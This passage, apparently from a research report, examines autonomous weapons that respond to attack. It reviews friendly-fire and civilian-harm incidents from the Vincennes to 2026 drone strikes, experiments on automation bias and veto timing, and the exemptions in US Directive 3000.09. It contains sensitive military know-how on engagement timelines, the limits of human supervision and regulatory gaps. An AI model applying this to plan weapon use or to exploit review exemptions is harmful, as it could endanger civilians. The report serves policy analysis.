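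Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, describes similar limits on American weapons that search for targets without a supervisor. Designers restrict them to listed types of target, a defined area and a set time. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979, lay in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It could act alone with little risk of hitting the wrong target because it did not respond to surface ships, there were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew which waters to avoid.

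On land these conditions are much harder to meet. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon designed to find missile launchers that fired and then drove away, like a truck-mounted launcher in the radar case. It could fly 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack any vehicle that matched a target in its library. Work reports that the tests succeeded, but the Pentagon never put it into service because the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, particularly when it searched larger areas or for longer. A data link would have let a person supervise it, but would have added cost and given an enemy new weaknesses to exploit.

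The search area that worried the Pentagon was about 160 square kilometres. In the radar case, allowing automatic return fire for only ten minutes of the flight would cover 4,800 square kilometres, thirty times as much. LOCAAS is a better precedent than Phalanx for automatic strikes on ground targets, and its history counts against allowing them. It does not rule them out, because a radar that has just guided a missile is easier to identify than a silent launcher under a tree.

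Harpy is harder to reconcile with these explanations, because no one supervises it after launch and the area it searches may contain villages. The best legal argument for it is that military radars transmit recognisable signals and are military objectives by nature, but this does not establish whether civilians are near the radar. If Harpy has attracted less criticism than other autonomous weapons, this may be partly because few people outside the armed forces using it learn what it has hit.

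### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which compared the data Aegis had recorded with what the crew had told their captain.

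The recordings showed that the airliner climbed steadily and transmitted a civilian identification code. The crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and associated it with a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. Fogarty thought the military code had probably come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had apparently left his identification equipment set to the airport's distance while the airliner flew on, so it picked up that aircraft's signal instead.

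The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed much of the error to stress and to scenario fulfilment in a crew that expected an attack. But the design made the mistake easier to make. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending from a series of numbers on a small separate display. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into showing this on the large screens.

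The machine's measurement was therefore correct, but one operator's setting was probably wrong, and the display contributed to a false report of the measurement. Most of the failure was in the interaction between the machine and its crew. The captain gave the order to fire, so the weapon did not fire automatically.

Work attributes the disaster to cognitive overload and suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented it. This is plausible, since a program could have warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing. But it supports giving people better information, not letting the ship fire by itself. The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to shoot, nearly nine times the 25 seconds available in the radar case.

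### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to Kuwait on 23 March 2003. Its descent towards the battery resembled that of an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot's software classified the aircraft as one. The battery's equipment sent an identification request and received no reply. The battery's crew, who believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen.

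The British board of inquiry found technical, human and organisational faults. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the threat Iraq posed. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to check with other units.

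The American crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it. This suggests judging any automatic response by whether a few more seconds of tracking would probably change the classification. An aircraft with no crew can often wait that long, whereas the Patriot crew thought their lives depended on firing at once.

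On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts that officers ordered the launchers to be made ready in response to the apparent missile. They did not realise that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire once the launchers were ready. The false track was a machine error, but the misunderstanding about the mode was a failure between the machine and its operators, who thought they still had to decide whether to fire.

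On 24 March, between these two shootdowns, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took the radar for an Iraqi missile site and fired a HARM at it, but nobody was hurt. He had good reason to feel threatened, since a Patriot had shot down the Tornado the day before. The incident looks very like the radar case. Software that fired whenever a missile radar locked on would have made the same mistake. Recognising the Patriot's signal as friendly could have prevented it. A better response would have been to evade and tell the battery to stop.

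The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. In its 2005 report, the Board criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units. It also noted that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, while the war had involved only nine ballistic missiles alongside about 41,000 coalition flights.

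Those figures show why a low error rate gave little protection. Patriots were designed to face many enemy missiles but were operating among many friendly aircraft. They shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500, and many of those flights never came near a Patriot. But they engaged only nine missiles, so about 18% of their eleven engagements were mistakes.

### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

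On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. As American jets returned to the carrier, the cruiser fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets. The first missile destroyed its target, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

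The *Gettysburg* had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile. Air Force Times (2025) describes how the confusion arose, based on the Navy's investigation. Link 16, the network American ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

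TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes further equipment problems. The system that signals aircraft to identify themselves was malfunctioning, and the people on duty did not know it. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. The Navy later found that the identification problem affected other ships too. It has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

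The shootdown was avoidable despite these faults. Investigators held the captain responsible and judged his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and it took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and the failure of the captain's subordinates to challenge him firmly. It does not mention the faulty identification system, although the full investigation describes a crew misled partly by equipment they wrongly believed was working.

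Human supervision also failed to stop the firing quickly. A supervisor can do little about a missile that arrives in seconds if intervening takes minutes. One of the aircrew radioed "Stop shooting at us", but Air Force Times reports that the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to give an order to hold or cease fire. By then both missiles had long since reached or passed their targets.

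Full automation would not necessarily have saved the jet, because a computer that relied on the same identification system would have had the same false picture. Information from outside the ship's sensors, such as the carrier's list of aircraft still to land, might have saved it. An automated aircraft would likewise need to know which friendly forces were nearby, and to hold its fire if that information stopped arriving.

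### Mistakes in the 2026 fighting with Iran

The confirmed shootdowns of friendly aircraft in the war that began in 2026 do not yet show that an automatic weapon selected the wrong target. On the night of 1 March, Washington time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived.

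Later reports say a crewed fighter shot down the jets, although the term "air defences" suggests a ground battery. SOF News' *Kuwait Shoots Down Three U.S. Jets* attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti pilot flying an F-18. Swarajya's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Mistakenly Shot Down Three US F-15 Jets* (2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on three people familiar with the initial findings, that this pilot fired three missiles. If these reports are correct, the case is evidence about how people identify aircraft under pressure and should not count as a failure of automatic air defence.

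On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command's preliminary finding is that another US aircraft wrongly targeted the jet after a series of Iranian drone and missile attacks (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An American official told the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The investigation continues, and the military has not said what misled the other crew or how much of the engagement was automatic.

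An explosion in Bahrain on 9 March shows the separate danger of intercepting targets above people's homes. It injured 32 civilians, including children, and the US military said an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood. On 21 March, Bahrain's government acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved in intercepting a drone there, Reuters reported (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026). In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair conclude with moderate to high confidence that an American-operated interceptor passed over the area. They think its explosion caused most of the damage, partly because they saw no debris from an Iranian drone.

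The cause remains disputed, and none of this shows whether a person or the software chose to fire. Even if a drone was there, the interceptor may have done much of the harm. An automated aircraft that can intercept missiles therefore needs a map of where it is allowed to intercept them, as it would for strikes on the ground.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

The best-known reports of drones choosing targets without human input come from the war in Ukraine. These drones attacked without having been fired on first, so the cases provide evidence about machine targeting but little about how an aircraft would respond to attack.

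The earliest of these attacks took place near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in about mid-2024 and became public in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes ten Ukrainian drones that cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without further human input. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they killed at least two soldiers. The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not use systems that select and engage targets without a person.

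Kokhanovskyy said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, the drones selected which people to attack within an area the operators had chosen. The attack could have been lawful if the area contained only enemy soldiers who were still able to fight, but the operators could not have stopped it if a soldier surrendered or a civilian walked in. As a developer, he also has an interest in making his product sound effective. His account is credible enough to take seriously, but it includes no figures for how many people the drones examined, correctly ignored or misidentified.

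More physical evidence exists for the attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that drew on Ukrainian experts, military officials and forensic investigators. The drone was one of a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the Molniya drones that struck the city, but no antennas through which an operator could have steered them.

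The software is stronger evidence than the missing antenna that a drone chose its own target, since a drone without an antenna could have been flying to fixed coordinates. On one unencrypted computer, experts found terrain images for navigation and code showing which types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. This evidence comes from one side in the war, although the newspaper's reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

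The drone did not reach the propane tanks at the petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) attributes this to the drone's failure to get around a building, so the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been a navigation error rather than a misidentified target. A person steering by video might have avoided the building, or might have hit it too.

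This drone, which reports call fully autonomous, may be only semi-autonomous under the American definition. That category includes weapons that choose only within a group of targets selected by a person. Work's example is the CBU-105, a bomb whose 40 small warheads each find a vehicle within such a group. A drone that picks a tank at one named petrol station looks rather similar. The drones near Bakhmut, which reportedly searched an area for whoever was there, are much more clearly autonomous.

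Most drones in the war still have less autonomy than this. Meduza reports that both sides use machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, when a drone locks on to a target that its operator has already chosen. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and a former Ukrainian defence minister has described similar Ukrainian tests in Crimea. An aircraft that evaded or jammed by itself would not need the ability to choose targets. One that struck back at a radar would need some form of that ability, though radar signals are usually easier to classify than people or fuel tanks seen through a small camera.

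### What the record leaves out

Much of the evidence is secret or missing. The US Navy redacted many conclusions of the *Gettysburg* investigation, along with the names of those it held responsible and any punishments. The other side in a war may never reveal which of its radars an anti-radiation missile destroyed, or who was beside them. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a data link may leave no video or operator log. Mistaken strikes on an ally usually lead to an inquiry because the ally demands one, but a mistaken strike on an enemy village may leave only conflicting accounts from the two sides.

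No public record exists of how often a system or its crew correctly held fire, so it is impossible to say how good the supervisors were. If Patriot's software had wrongly classified 100 friendly aircraft as threats in 2003, two shootdowns would mean that crews had caught 98% of the errors. If it had misclassified only two aircraft, the crews would have caught none. The published inquiries would look much the same in either case. Armed forces could record these near misses, as airlines do, and the totals would be far more informative than a record of disasters alone.

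The successes are also hard to interpret. Phalanx guns have spent decades at sea with few publicly known errors, but crews keep them out of automatic mode much of the time, and most never encounter a real missile. Guns that so rarely fire in combat would make few errors even if they were bad at identifying threats.

There are very few publicly documented cases of an uncrewed aircraft striking back, and none of those described here was automatic. The Predator that fired at an Iraqi fighter in 2002, for example, had an operator. The closest match to the radar case is the F-16 near Najaf, which attacked a friendly radar even though it had a trained pilot aboard.

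## Experiments on human supervisors of automated weapons

In the radar case, an operator can influence the response only if the warning reaches the control station and the operator's reply reaches the aircraft before the missile arrives. Whether 25 seconds is enough depends on the radio link, the operator and the proposed response.

### A time budget for the radar case

Satellite links are slow by this standard. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* puts the delay between the United States and a drone over Yemen at about a second. GA-ASI's *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World*, a manufacturer's account of a test with an MQ-9A drone, reports that low-orbit satellites shorten the delay significantly but gives no figure.

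The time a person needs is harder to establish, because experimenters usually set a time limit instead of measuring how long a trained officer takes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave volunteers 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, gave people overseeing a delivery drone 10 seconds to watch a problem develop and up to 7 more to choose a response.

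The quick column below assumes a control station within direct radio range, and the slow column assumes a satellite link.

| Step | Quick | Slow | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft detects the launch | 1 s | 5 s | Assumed |
| The data reach the operator | About 0 s | 1 s | CorpWatch for the satellite link |
| The screen shows the warning | 1 s | 2 s | Assumed |
| The operator decides | 7 s | 17 s | Time limits in the experiments |
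| The answer reaches the aircraft | About 0 s | 1 s | CorpWatch for the satellite link |
| Total | 9 s | 26 s | |

In the quick case the answer arrives with 16 seconds left. In the slow case it arrives one second after the missile.

Shooting down the missile also takes time. If the aircraft's interceptor is as fast as the missile, they approach each other at 1,600 metres per second. To hit the missile at least 2 km away, the aircraft must fire before the missile comes within 4 km, which happens 20 seconds after its launch. An operator could approve the shot with 11 seconds to spare in the quick case, but would be 6 seconds late in the slow one.

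An operator with a veto has the same deadline as one who must approve the shot, but the aircraft fires if it receives no reply. In the slow case, the steps other than the decision take nine seconds in total, which leaves the operator 11 seconds to spot a mistake. If hills hid the missile until it was 6 km away, the aircraft would have to fire within 2.5 seconds. The slow link and screen alone would take four, so only permission given in advance would allow an interception. Evading and jamming work best if they start at once, so waiting for an operator makes little sense for either.

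Speed is a much weaker argument for an automatic strike on the radar. An equally fast return missile cannot reach the radar before the enemy's missile reaches the aircraft, so waiting for the operator loses no protection. A faster missile might get there in time. At 1,200 metres per second it would cover the 20 km in about 17 seconds, so it would have to leave within eight seconds of the enemy launch, and even in the quick case approval would come about a second too late. This delay matters only if the enemy's missile needs the radar's guidance to the end. If the purpose is to hit a truck before it drives off in five minutes, a person has time to decide, although another aircraft may have to take the shot.

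### How often people follow wrong advice

An operator who has enough time may still accept whatever the software recommends. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's, practised on five pictures and then identified ten more in which some features were partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer. They changed it 23% of the time.

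People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch their answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who had misidentified every practice picture switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

Switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence of which people take advice from AI than of how often trained people would trust it too much.

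Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey who had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and civilians did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

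Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference, but accept that they have not proved it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common. They were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice pictures right compared with the civilians' 52%. The cadets were students, not experienced drone operators.

The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust, but this figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only the trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But their analysis uses 1,592 trials, which is close to the total number in which civilians received AI advice on the easier pictures (702 civilians × 5 pictures × about 45% ≈ 1,580). It therefore seems to include trials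 in which people were right, the AI agreed and they kept their answer.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian ally. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had told them it could make mistakes agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

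These results differ from the cadets' partly because Holbrook and colleagues' percentages cover only cases of disagreement. The tasks also differed, because the cadets could look at the aircraft again and check its wings against the guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory. In the radar case, an operator with a clear camera image of the radar truck is in roughly the cadets' position. One who sees only a symbol labelled "hostile radar" has nothing to check, so approval would add little to the software's identification.

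Experts may be less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias in such experts found much weaker evidence of it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on military dilemmas, no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. This is only modestly reassuring, because people may not notice how much advice has influenced them.

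Military training does not fully remove AI's influence on human decisions. *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility* describes an experiment in which cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk to others. The published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), concludes that the AI's behaviour affected the cadets' decisions and that they felt less responsible when they worked with it.

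### Supervising several aircraft at once

Air forces want one person to supervise several drones. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people with drone, military or flying experience each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person used one of four versions of the control screen, with three people per version. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person vetoed the action in a box shown for up to 30 seconds beforehand.

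During the mission, commanders cancelled some targets by chat message. Participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busy sessions, which had 13 unexpected events, and one in the quieter sessions, which had seven such events. Each person had about three chances to make this mistake in a busy session and two in a quieter one, so the error rates were roughly 19% and 4%. The cancelled bombing raid in the radar case would pose the same problem.

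Overloaded participants coped in different ways. One concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to control all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes, sent a second through a dangerous area and missed six targets. Ignoring some of the aircraft worked better overall, but it would be a poor strategy for a supervisor whose job is to stop mistaken shots, since one might come from an aircraft the supervisor is ignoring.

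Every participant had four drones, so the experiment cannot show how accuracy or reaction time changes with more drones. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates how many aircraft one person could handle in a simulation. When the model included the time aircraft spend waiting for attention, its estimate fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lose track of the situation. It fell by 36% even when the person only had to step in for exceptions. For example, an estimate of 12 aircraft would fall to four in the worst case, or to about eight if the person only handled exceptions.

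Simultaneous attacks are harder still. If enemy missiles threaten three aircraft at once and the operator needs seven seconds for each, the operator finishes the three decisions 9, 16 and 23 seconds after launch in the quick case, and the third is three seconds too late for interception. With a veto, the third aircraft would fire before the operator had finished considering its shot.

One person can supervise many more vehicles when only directing them as a group. In a DARPA programme on swarms, one team designed its system so that a single operator could deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team's fleet for the final exercise had 183 vehicles, including 139 aircraft. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the programme divided the work into five roles, including a commander,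 an operator and an engineer who watched the vehicles' health. Judging a swarm's targets is a separate task from monitoring it. If an operator spent seven seconds on each alarm, one alarm from each of the 139 aircraft would take about 16 minutes.

A supervisor piloting a nearby fighter would avoid the satellite delay, but must also fly the aircraft and may be under attack too. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot who receives a rapid list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly tagged as a threat.

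### Approving a wrong strike and failing to stop one

Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. An operator who approves a strike on an airport radar on a machine's advice makes an error of commission, while a supervisor who lets an automatic strike on that radar go ahead makes an error closer to omission.

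Most of the evidence concerns errors of commission, not omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure omissions because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. Cummings and Mitchell classed every weapon fired at a wrong target as an error of commission, even in the veto group, where the software fired and the person failed to intervene.

That group destroyed more wrong targets than two of the other three, which they saw as a sign of automation bias. But the group had only three people, and the differences were not statistically significant. The group with the least automated help, which worked from a plain table of text, also destroyed more wrong targets than those same two groups, so the errors may have had causes other than automation bias. Earlier experiments by Heath Ruff and colleagues, which Cummings and Mitchell review, found that requiring a person's consent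 worked better than manual control, while the results for vetoes were mixed. This is too little evidence to estimate how many more wrong shots occur when a person can only veto them than when a person must approve them.

A better reason to prefer approval for strikes on the ground is that an unsure operator may be inclined to do nothing. People blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. Doing nothing lets the aircraft fire on the village if the operator has only a veto, but not if the aircraft needs approval. For an interception over open sea, a veto is the better default, because doing nothing then protects the aircraft at little risk to anyone.

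Faas and colleagues tested how people behave when a machine limits their choices. They divided 274 people into groups that could choose from six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Every group could also reject all the actions offered. Participants with a single option rejected it in only 22 of about 700 decisions. They decided faster than the others and were right more often, but felt less responsible when the drone crashed.

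Their compliance was mostly sensible, because the software offered a correct action in the first nine of the ten situations and rejecting it would not have solved the problem. The study therefore provides little evidence of whether they would have caught a bad recommendation. It does suggest that a person with one button may not feel that they made the decision, even if the armed forces later hold them responsible for it.

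### Training and screen design

Reliable software can be harder to supervise than erratic software. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 500 correct identifications has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Exercises that include false alarms can give operators experience with such errors. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had rarely practised recognising false alarms.

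Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the AI's advice. But participants in their experiments already had to give an answer first, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first also takes seconds that the operator may not have. Giving the operator independent evidence, such as a camera image beside the radar signal, seems more promising, though nobody has tested it on the radar case.

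Adding decision aids to a display can worsen the operator's performance. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's display highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded and recommended changes to the schedule. In the busy sessions, its users scored lower than users of every other version because they spent too much effort rearranging future attacks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

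Tiredness also matters. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that pointed out possible targets to people looking for undersea threats. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert, but their detection rate with it held up as they tired. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A supervisor at the end of a long shift might therefore approve a mistaken strike with little hesitation, so shift length matters as much to safety as screen layout.

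### Whether a veto makes a response lawful

A supervisor's veto does not change whether the target is a military objective or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. It can count as a precaution under Article 57, but only to the extent that the supervisor has the time and information to use it. If the supervisor has three seconds and sees only the software's label, a commander cannot reasonably rely on the veto to prevent an attack on an airport radar. Some automatic responses can be lawful without a veto, such as shooting down a missile over empty sea.

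Even a well-informed person can approve the wrong target. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the author's command of a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, where they must judge intentions, but he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean. His distinction fits the radar case well, since the interception happens in the sky but the strike is beside a village.

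A veto that rarely works can also do harm by shifting blame onto the supervisor. *Who is controlling whom?*, which reports experiments on AI in security decisions, warns that people who supervise AI risk becoming "moral scapegoats" for its mistakes. It considers reversing the roles, so that the person acts and the AI checks. For a strike on the radar, an operator would give the order, and the software could refuse it if the target lay in a prohibited area. There is usually time for this, because the strike can wait for a person.

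Limits on area, time and target type that people set before take-off may provide more human direction than a last-second veto. The limits still work if the enemy jams the link or several alarms arrive at once, and the people who set them have time to consult maps, lawyers and each other.

Limits set in advance add more human direction when they are tighter. If five planners spend two hours studying the 4,800 square kilometres that the aircraft can reach in ten minutes, they can give each square kilometre 7.5 seconds of attention, about as long as an operator gets for one decision. Spread over the 144,000 square kilometres of the five-hour flight, the same work allows only a quarter of a second each, so broad limits can provide as little real human control as a rushed veto.

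None of these experiments compared a veto with limits set in advance, so the case for limits rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Such limits also cannot deal with events the planners did not foresee, such as refugees arriving in the village. A supervisor who learns of this at half past ten could switch off automatic strikes for the rest of the flight and leave evasion, jamming and interception on. The supervisor can take minutes to make that decision, and it is a much better use of a person than judging a single shot in seven seconds.

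## What governments require and what surveys find people accept

American policy is more lenient toward an uncrewed aircraft that defends itself than toward one that searches for targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It binds the department and its forces, adding to their legal duties without changing the law.

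### What Directive 3000.09 requires of every weapon

The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, whether kinetic, like a missile, or non-kinetic, like jamming. It does not cover unarmed aircraft, cyber capabilities or mines. Evasion is not a use of force, so the rules on approving weapons barely apply to it.

The best-known requirement, in paragraph 1.2.a, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a note on autonomous weapons policy, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Many people wrongly believe that a person must also approve each shot. The commander who switches on automatic return fire at six in the morning could satisfy the requirement.

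"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that called it "a flexible term" and said the right level of human judgement could differ even between functions of the same weapon. This flexibility makes sense because jamming a radar needs less judgement than bombing one. But the directive sets no minimum for either, so an official could call very little human involvement in a ground strike appropriate.

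The more specific clauses do more to restrain a machine. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. If its link is jammed, the aircraft cannot ask, so it must stop. This rule would prevent the aircraft from firing back after it had strayed outside its permitted area. It would not reliably prevent the eleven o'clock strike after headquarters had cancelled the bombing raid, unless the commander had set her permission to expire.

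Controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The officers whose Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 lacked this knowledge. Testing must include "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which should mean decoys and false transmitters. If engineers change the software after operational testing, they must check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. An overnight update to the library of radar signals would need this check.

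The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and expressly excludes never firing as a way to reach the lowest possible risk. That is reasonable for a gun protecting a ship's crew, but the same definition covers an aircraft with no one aboard, which can hold fire much more often.

### Which defensive weapons skip senior review

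Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

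Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four groups of weapons from this process. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator selects their targets. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment) are also exempt. The other two groups are operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel, either to defend bases and crewed platforms or to defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The table applies these rules to an uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own response.

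| Response | If an operator can stop it in time | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Evade | No weapon to review | No weapon to review |
| Jam the radar | Exempt | Exempt |
| Shoot down the missile | Exempt | Senior review |
| Strike the radar or launcher | Apparently exempt | Senior review |
| Strike people | Senior review | Senior review |

The fourth row is surprising because the exemption is broader for uncrewed vehicles than for bases and crewed platforms. For bases and crewed platforms, it covers only "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. For uncrewed vehicles, the weapon only has to be defending them, with no requirement that the defence be local, that the weapon intercept anything, or that the attack be urgent. The directive's flow chart repeats the difference, so it is probably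 not a drafting mistake.

Read literally, the exemptions would let a supervised drone enter service without senior review even if it bombs radars to protect itself. A crewed fighter with the same automatic weapon would need that review, because its exemption covers only intercepting attacks. This is the wrong way round, since the fighter has a crew to protect. The drone's exemption may be broader because uncrewed vehicles also face slow threats, such as a boat that tries to tow a drone vessel away. Limiting both exemptions to interception would remove the anomaly and barely reduce the drone's protection, because its return shot probably arrives too late to save it.

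The restriction to materiel targets does not protect the radar's crew. A radar truck counts as equipment even with four soldiers inside, so the exemption seems to depend on the weapon's intended target rather than on who is likely to die.

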